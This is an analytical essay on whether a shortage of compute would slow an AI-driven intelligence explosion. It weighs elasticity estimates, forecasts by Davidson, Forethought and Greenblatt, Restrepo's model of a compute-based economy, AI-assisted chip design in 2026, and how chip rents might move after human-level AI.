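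The baseline estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1 and would make compute and labour mild complements, although the paper describes its robustness tests as qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onward, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1 as well. The second version stays near or below zero in every test. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. I read this as modest evidence that compute limits research, but the dataset is too small and patchy to measure how much.

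### Davidson's replies

Davidson had already answered the version of the objection that relies on manufacturing. He writes that economists' estimates are noisy and that most describe what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods r tends to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers might do that in days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude.

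These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 6, but they don't show that the true ceiling is higher. Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AIs work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour replaces compute entirely. He agrees this is not feasible. AIs think on chips, and a model like GPT-5 would use at least 100 billion operations to write down the result of a single operation.

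His other replies concern AI research directly.

**Smaller experiments.** Researchers may be able to learn what they need from training runs much smaller than those at the frontier. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent enough on research other than its final training runs to pay for about 9,000 experiments, each a thousandth the size of those final runs combined.

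But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would perform with more compute. Choosing between methods is harder, because the best method at a small scale can be worse than others at a large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Smaller experiments also bring only a one-time gain unless AIs keep getting better at extrapolating from them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, shrinking every experiment by a fixed factor doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs.

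**Better choice of experiments.** AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, rank ideas more carefully and stop failing runs early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some situations AI systems already predict which research ideas will work better than human experts do. These methods can only save compute that researchers now waste. If one experiment in ten is useful, perfect selection would make the same chips ten times as productive. After that, the developer would need to add chips or run experiments that use less compute.

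When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. This is Davidson's most important reply, because it removes the assumption behind the ceiling. If better software lets the same compute run A times as many experiments and A times as many AI researchers, the inputs become AK and AL, and the formula gives A times the output, so the ceiling rises as the software improves.

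A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays the same because the frontier moves up as efficiency improves. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since researchers and small experiments multiplied during the same decade and may have hidden the shortage. A developer could also stop enlarging its best model for a while and use the freed compute for more experiments. This would work only if training and inference both kept getting more efficient, because when inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly limits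 overall progress.

**Smarter and faster researchers.** Factory data cover increases in the number of workers but not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. But in the formula, better researchers are just a larger L, so the same limit applies. They help beyond that limit only if they need fewer experiments to reach a conclusion, so this reply depends on the previous ones.

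Davidson finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress at least tenfold. Many people would share that intuition, but nobody has observed anything like this scenario, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a limit below tenfold.

Developers can also improve a finished model with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which often take little compute. A compute shortage would have to block all such routes to stop progress. But Davidson acknowledges elsewhere that the gains from improving one underlying model may diminish quickly, so these routes seem better suited to prolonging an intelligence explosion than to sustaining it.

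Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means a shortage of compute would do little to slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but might slow the later ones a great deal. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. The replies that experiments could use less compute and be better chosen justify a higher r than the factory estimates do, but they don't justify much confidence in his range.

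### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden's forecast for Forethought holds compute constant and starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. They stress that the model is a rough calculation and that they have little faith in the exact numbers.

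The forecast assumes an elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling. It also attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress in one year would require six years of software progress in that year. At the manufacturing estimate, where the ceiling is just under 6, that would be impossible however many AIs the developer ran. At r = −0.2, it would take about 100 times today's research labour, and ten years of overall progress in one year would take about 100,000 times today's research labour. The 60 percent figure could therefore still hold under a mild compute bottleneck, but the 20 percent figure is much more sensitive to one.

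The estimated initial speed-up is less sensitive to a compute bottleneck than it looks. With an elasticity of 1 (r = 0), the paper's formula gives a 15-fold acceleration when the AIs take over, after allowing for researchers duplicating each other's work. With r at −0.2, the same labour gives about 7.5-fold. The paper uses a median of 8, which in effect already allows for a bottleneck of about that strength at the start, but not in the later stages.

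Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached roughly even odds by a similar route. He estimated that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year, while compute grew fourfold and useful research labour 1.6-fold. From conversations with researchers, he guessed that they would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. His first calculation contained an error, and a reader supplied a corrected version that he accepted:

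0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The division gives the returns when both inputs grow, and multiplying by 0.6 adjusts for compute staying fixed. The result, 0.9, is just short of what an explosion needs. Greenblatt then suggested that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency might be worth two doublings of labour, since it makes AIs more capable as well as reducing the compute they need to run. That would raise the result to 1.8. Even odds are sensible when changing one assumption moves the result across the threshold. He also sets a lower bar than Davidson, a 500-fold gain in effective compute beyond the existing trend.

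The weight on compute matters most. In other interviews, for the AI 2027 scenario, researchers expected to be only 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute. That implies a weight of about 0.22 and raises Greenblatt's estimate from 0.9 to 1.4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the weight at about two-thirds, based on the share of research money that goes to compute. They therefore have to divide their estimates of the returns by three, which brings all of them below 1.

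Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use the undivided estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 to calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, if no other bottleneck appears. When divided, the estimates fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down after its initial jump. This difference is a large part of why Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

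Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts the idea of an intelligence explosion on more general grounds. He argues that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is the ceiling formula with r = −1 and a = 0.1.

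One of his examples supports the other side, though. The research effort needed to keep up Moore's law rose about 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output, far above the threshold of 1. The comparison makes the case for software look stronger than it is, because chipmakers also built ever more expensive factories. But it shows that falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration.

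Thorstad also disputes a more ambitious claim than Forethought's forecast, namely sustained growth over several orders of magnitude. He grants that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas may not prevent a modest advance beyond current knowledge. His objections are strongest against an explosion that continues for many rounds, and they don't rule out a few years of very fast progress.

### What research agents had changed by 2026

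AI systems were doing a large part of the work at leading developers by the second half of 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AIs completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 percent in March. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

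Activity increased more than the pace of progress did. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic staff reported that the company's Mythos model made them four times as productive. Greenblatt thought the figure was nearer 1.6, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold rise in productivity would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2-fold, because progress also requires compute. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold rise would less than double the pace.

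People were also still a bottleneck. When OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit separately, as a share of research tasks that only people can do, which shrinks as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

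These results can't yet show how severe the compute bottleneck will be. If research labour rises fourfold, the production model predicts that research will speed up by a factor of 2.0 at r = 0, 1.9 at r = −0.2 and 1.6 at r = −1. Nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to tell these apart. The predictions differ widely only once labour has grown at least a hundredfold, and by then an explosion might already be under way.

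Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which a developer gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares what they discover. They also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Finding out would take as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

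## Supply and demand for compute after human-level AI

Human-level AI could do nearly any skilled job, so buyers in every industry would bid against AI developers for the chips to run it, which would affect how many were left for AI research. Customers paid rising rents for old chips in much of 2026, when AI could take over only parts of most jobs, and demand could be far stronger for AI that could do whole jobs.

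### How many workers the world's chips could replace

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could run 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per chip. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could support about 290 million workers, equal to 8 percent of the roughly 3.6 billion people who have jobs. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, there would be as many AI workers as human ones by around the spring of 2028.

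This arithmetic assumes that AI can do everything a person does at work, which for many jobs would also require robots. It also assumes that every chip runs finished models, but OpenAI used only about 44 percent of its compute for that in 2025. If the rest of the world used the same share, the chips would support 130 million workers instead of 290 million, and parity would come about nine months later.

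The number of workers per chip is far less certain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million workers on the same hardware. Estimates based on the human brain are lower. Restrepo (2025) estimates in *We Won’t be Missed* that the brain runs at 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, 10 to 1,000 times the speed of an H100. The table applies each figure to 20 million H100-equivalents and counts eight hours of work a day as one worker.

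| Basis | Workers per chip | Workers in total | Years until parity if the stock triples annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Epoch AI's interval | 625 | 12.5 billion | Already past |
| Epoch AI's median | 15 | 290 million | 2.3 |
| Bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 0.8 | 17 million | 4.9 |
| Brain at 10^16 FLOP/s | 0.3 | 6 million | 5.8 |
| Brain at 10^18 FLOP/s | 0.003 | 60,000 | 10 |

A hundredfold error in the number of workers per chip moves the date by only about four years, as long as the stock of chips keeps tripling every year. It probably won't do that for ten years, so the date in the last row could easily be much too early. The median estimate of workers per chip may be optimistic too. It gives 2 billion workers for the 137 million H100-equivalents that current trends imply by the end of 2027, while Li and Bye's memory-based count for the leading models was at most about a third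 of that.

### What an hour of chip time would be worth

Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. If an AI could do the engineer's whole job and wages stayed at $50 an hour, a chip that did the work of 15 people would complete about 117 hours of human work a day, worth $5,800. An hour of chip time would then be worth $243, nearly 90 times the $2.74 an hour it cost to rent an H100 in October 2026.

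Most people earn much less than software engineers. If about half of the world's income goes to labour, the average worker earns roughly $8 an hour, and an hour of chip time that replaced average workers would be worth $39, still 14 times the October rent. At the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, where a chip replaces less than one worker, an hour of chip time would be worth $14 if it replaced engineers but only about $2.20, less than the rent, if it replaced average workers. It would then be profitable to automate engineers but not most other jobs.

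At a rent of $2.74, the chip time that replaces an hour of human work costs 56 cents, compared with a wage of $50. This gap could not last long, because employers would bid for chips until the rent rose, the wage fell, or both. The chips could run 290 million AI workers, equal to only 8 percent of the workforce, so I would expect rents to rise more than wages fell at first. But 290 million is many times the number of people who write software, so pay in the best-paid computer-based jobs could fall quickly while most other wages hardly moved. The argument that a developer with human-level AI would outbid everyone else for chips depends on the gap between rents and wages.

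Higher rents would sharply reduce the number of chips a laboratory could rent. With $1 billion a year, it could rent about 42,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour, 2,900 at $39, or 470 at $243. A laboratory that owns its chips, or has leased them at a fixed price, could keep running experiments but would give up the revenue from selling their compute. At $39 an hour, OpenAI would forgo about $590 billion in sales if it spent a year using all the compute it used at the end of 2025 for research. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might accept that, but its investors and creditors might not.

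### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out where such an economy would end up. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work:

X = L + Q ÷ α

X is the amount of work that gets done, L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines use. Restrepo takes human-level AI to mean that α is finite for every kind of work. On Epoch AI's median figures, α is about 12 minutes of H100 time per hour of human work.

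He then divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, transporting goods and advancing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, literature and, he suggests, academic economics. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Suppose AI ran every farm and factory but only people maintained the power grid. As everything else expanded, a shortage of grid workers would hold the economy back, and their pay would rise until it was worth using AI instead, whatever finite amount of compute that took.

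If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the human workforce measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Total output is A(Q + H), so people and compute no longer multiply each other's output as they did before. Suppose A is constant and Q starts equal to H and triples every year. Q + H then grows from 2 times H to 4, 10 and 28 times H over three years. Output doubles in the first year, grows 2.5-fold in the second and 2.8-fold in the third, approaching the growth rate of compute. The human share of income falls from 50 percent to 25, 10 and then less than 4 percent.

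People still earn wages because they save compute that has other uses. An hour of human work pays A × α, the value of the compute that would replace it. Restrepo shows that total wages are at least as high as they were before AI, because people could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. He acknowledges that this argument can fail if the zone would have to compete with AI for land or energy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gives a worse outlook for workers whom AI can replace. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and their pay falls with it, while part of the gain goes to the owners of computing infrastructure, energy and land. Better software has a similar effect in Restrepo's formula. If it cuts α fourfold in a year, the wage at a given rent also falls fourfold.

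Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, which he calls "abundant compute", yet he also calls it scarce. It can be both because each additional unit of compute can always produce another A units of output, so its price settles at A rather than falling to zero. The rent on an H100, which fell for years until October 2025, would stop falling in Restrepo's long run.

How the price reaches that level depends on whether chips or software arrive first. If AI can already do the work but there are too few chips, the value of compute starts high and declines gradually to A. Companies automate the tasks that take the least compute first, and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, each breakthrough lets companies automate a whole kind of work at once. The value of compute can then jump upwards, because companies can put idle or poorly used chips to better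 use. This is the economic side of Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 contrast between early and late human-level AI. So chips might not stay cheap after the software arrives, even if there is a hardware overhang.

Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research. Output then grows faster than compute:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 2, output grows at one and a half times the rate of compute. Growth does not run away unless the supply of compute does. A planner who wanted the most welfare over time would give science extra compute early on and a smaller share later, about a third if β is 2 and society is patient. Private owners might give it less, because they capture only part of the benefit of a discovery.

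The model's main limitation for judging scarcity is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. But at a rent of $39 an hour, an H100 would repay its $26,000 price in about four weeks, before electricity and other costs. Investors would therefore pay for every chip that anyone could make, and chipmakers would raise their prices. The number of extra chips investors could get would depend on how quickly the industry could expand.

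### Better chips and more factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI could increase its own supply of hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which run more or better AI systems, which do more research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them to make more chips, which help produce better AI and robots.

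Both loops are slower than improving software, which can take effect after a training run of about three months. Factories need months to adopt a new chip technology and many more months to make a useful number of chips with it. Building a new factory takes years. Some steps in the chip-technology loop are faster than others. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, but better lithography from ASML requires building and installing new machines.

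Progress in either loop would accelerate if returns were above 1, the same test as for software. Forethought gives the chip-technology loop about a 65 percent chance of passing, because past returns to hardware research have been so high. It gives the production loop about an 80 percent chance. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design would push returns above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. Forethought calls these numbers very rough and leaves out regulation and conflict.

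A production loop can pass the test and still grow slowly at first. If a set of robots and factories took two years to build a second set, production would grow 41 percent a year. Sales of AI compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year without this loop, through better chips, rising budgets and the diversion of factories from other products. To match that pace just by adding more robots and factories, the system would have to double every nine months. The loop therefore looks more important for sustaining growth after those other sources run out than for ending a shortage in the first few years.

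Better chip technology could help sooner, but only modestly. Suppose AI doubled the pace of chip research, so that compute per dollar improved 69 percent a year instead of 30. With spending growing 70 percent a year, the amount of compute added annually would then grow 2.9-fold each year instead of 2.2-fold. By the third year, about 2.2 times as much new compute would be added as without the faster research. A developer whose software became four times as efficient in one year would gain more in that year than faster chip research would provide in three.

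Several things could delay both loops. Chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, so AI developers have little written data to train on. Engineers have to test hardware ideas in the physical world, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most of AI. The supply chain also runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies and governments might bargain over access or refuse it.

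Forethought estimates that chips could eventually improve about a hundredfold with current kinds of technology and a millionfold near a physical limit on energy use. It also estimates that chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. This shows that computing machinery can physically be reproduced quickly, but it is almost no evidence of how soon anyone could build a chip factory that does so.

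### AI in chip design by 2026

The chip-technology loop had started by 2026, though people still directed most of it. OpenAI used its own models to help design its first chip, Jalapeño, which is meant only for running trained models. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team took nine months to go from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024.

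OpenAI expected to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026, about 14 months after tape-out. Even if AI had done all the design work instantly, manufacturing, testing and preparation would still have taken those 14 months.

On three open models, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems that OpenAI chose for comparison. This would be a large gain where electricity is the limit. Measured per chip, the gain shrinks or disappears, because Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and the Nvidia chips at 1,200 or 1,400. From OpenAI's figures, one Jalapeño did about 11 percent more work than a GB200 on one model and roughly a fifth less than a GB300 on the other two. A more efficient chip may therefore relieve a shortage of power without relieving a shortage of chips, although each of these Nvidia chips also uses more silicon than a Jalapeño.

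Most of Jalapeño's advantage probably comes from its single-purpose design rather than from AI. AI's contribution is easier to see in individual circuits. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026) summarizes a technical report that OpenAI published in November. Changes proposed by AI models reduced the cell area of the vector unit by about 13 percent and that of the matrix unit by about 10 percent. A redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, which was already old when the chip came back from the factory.

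OpenAI then applied newer models to AMD's flagship graphics chip, which AMD's engineers had already heavily optimized. The models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent on important blocks of the chip. OpenAI said this took less than five months, compared with about a year without AI. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. A 14 percent gain across a whole chip would equal about six months of the usual 30 percent yearly improvement in price-performance. But 14 percent was the best result on any block, so the gain for the whole chip is probably smaller.

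Other companies had automated longer stretches of the process. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, started with a 219-word specification and produced the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The paper *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) compares the processor's performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. But the layout measures only 70 micrometres on each side, so more than 150,000 copies would fit into the area of an H100. Two months later, a new version of the agent designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first version had trouble with architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. Some engineers also suspected that the underlying models had seen similar open designs during training.

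Nvidia's NVCell system reduced one layout job from about ten months of work by eight engineers to an overnight run on a single GPU, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. But that job is only one of many steps in a chip project, and the slowest steps determine when the chip is ready.

Tom's Hardware reports that AI tools have so far made chip design teams more productive instead of smaller. One researcher, Nikolić, expects engineers to spend the time they save on designs they would not otherwise have attempted. AI also writes the low-level programs that run on new chips. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs on the Jalapeño chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as programs written by human experts. These gains arrive within weeks and don't require a factory, so early on AI may add more to the supply of compute by programming existing chips than by designing new ones.

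### More chips at higher prices

Compute is scarce in quantity when there are too few chips to run the copies or experiments that a project needs. It is scarce in price when anyone who wants chip time has to outbid someone else with a valuable use for it. The two often occur together, but compute can also be plentiful and expensive. If the stock tripled twice from its level at the end of 2025, the world would have 180 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2.6 billion AI workers on Epoch AI's median estimate. That would be an immense quantity by historical standards, but if each chip could still earn $39 an hour, renting one would cost far more than in 2026.

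*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) defines abundance by total spending instead of price. As a good becomes cheaper to make, it becomes abundant only if spending on it shrinks towards nothing. If its price falls tenfold and people use twice as much, spending drops by four-fifths. If they use twenty times as much, spending doubles, and the good still uses resources that other people want. Spending on large AI models rose slightly in November 2026 even though their average price fell sharply, so by Song's definition AI was not becoming abundant.

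Song also shows that a fixed stock of chips can lose its value. In one simulation, demand for the chips' output is fixed and better technology gets more out of each chip, so rental income falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In another, the chips put a firm limit on output and customers want more than the chips can produce, so rental income rises from 446 units to 607. The units are arbitrary and the simulations are not forecasts, but they show that rent depends on whether buyers have run out of valuable uses for chips, not only on how many chips there are.

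Developers have not run out of uses for compute so far. When OpenAI introduced its Jalapeño chip, hardware chief Richard Ho told Axios that the company would still need a lot of compute from Nvidia, AMD and others (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). In its June announcement, OpenAI described a cycle in which better chips lead to better models, more customers, more revenue and then more infrastructure. A company in that cycle uses each gain in efficiency to sell more, so its demand for chips keeps rising.

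### How long high rents could last

The argument that compute will stay scarce is that people will always find more for AI to do. Cheap AI workers could check every contract, search for drugs for rare diseases or test each company's decisions in thousands of simulations. Developers could use any spare chips to train larger models. In Restrepo's model, additional compute always has productive uses, because AI can also expand everything else the economy needs.

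Compute could become abundant if hardware and software keep improving quickly. If the stock of compute triples every year and better software cuts the compute needed per AI worker fourfold each year, the AI workforce grows 12-fold a year. Starting from 290 million, it would match the human workforce after about a year and outnumber it 140 to one after three. Those workers would still need machines, buildings, land, electricity and customers. Once these ran short, an extra worker would add little output, and the chips used to run more workers would lose value.

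The formula for research progress can also describe this case. Here L is all labour, human and AI, K is everything else that production requires, and each has a weight of one half. The table assumes that the average wage is $8 before any AI workers arrive, that K stays fixed for three years, and that every chip is used for paid work.

| Time | AI workers per human worker | Value of an H100-hour if elasticity is 1 | Value of an H100-hour if elasticity is 0.5 |
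|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.08 | $37 | $36 |
| 1 year | 1 | $111 | $70 |
| 2 years | 12 | $175 | $13 |
| 3 years | 140 | $210 | $0.49 |

A modest change in how easily labour can replace machines and materials is enough to turn a severe shortage of compute into a glut. With an elasticity of 1, labour can replace other inputs fairly easily. Each worker's output becomes less valuable, but better software lets a chip run so many more workers that its rent keeps rising. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rent doubles in the first year, then falls to less than a fifth of its October 2026 level by the third year, because the world has far more labour than it can use.

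In practice K would grow, because AI workers and robots could build more machines and power plants, and this would push rents above those in the last column. If machines and power plants took many years to build, the glut would come sooner, but chip factories would also take many years to build. Slow construction would reduce both the supply of chips and the demand for the AI labour they provide, so its overall effect on rents is hard to predict.

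On Epoch AI's median figures, rents are well above their 2026 level for at least the first year in both columns. That seems likely to me if human-level AI arrives soon and customers can adopt it quickly, because the world would start with far fewer AI workers than human ones. I am much less sure about the third year. A glut of ordinary AI labour would make chips cheap for AI research and leave developers with fewer profitable uses for them. An intelligence explosion that had been short of chips could then speed up, unless developers had moved on to models that took far more compute to run.
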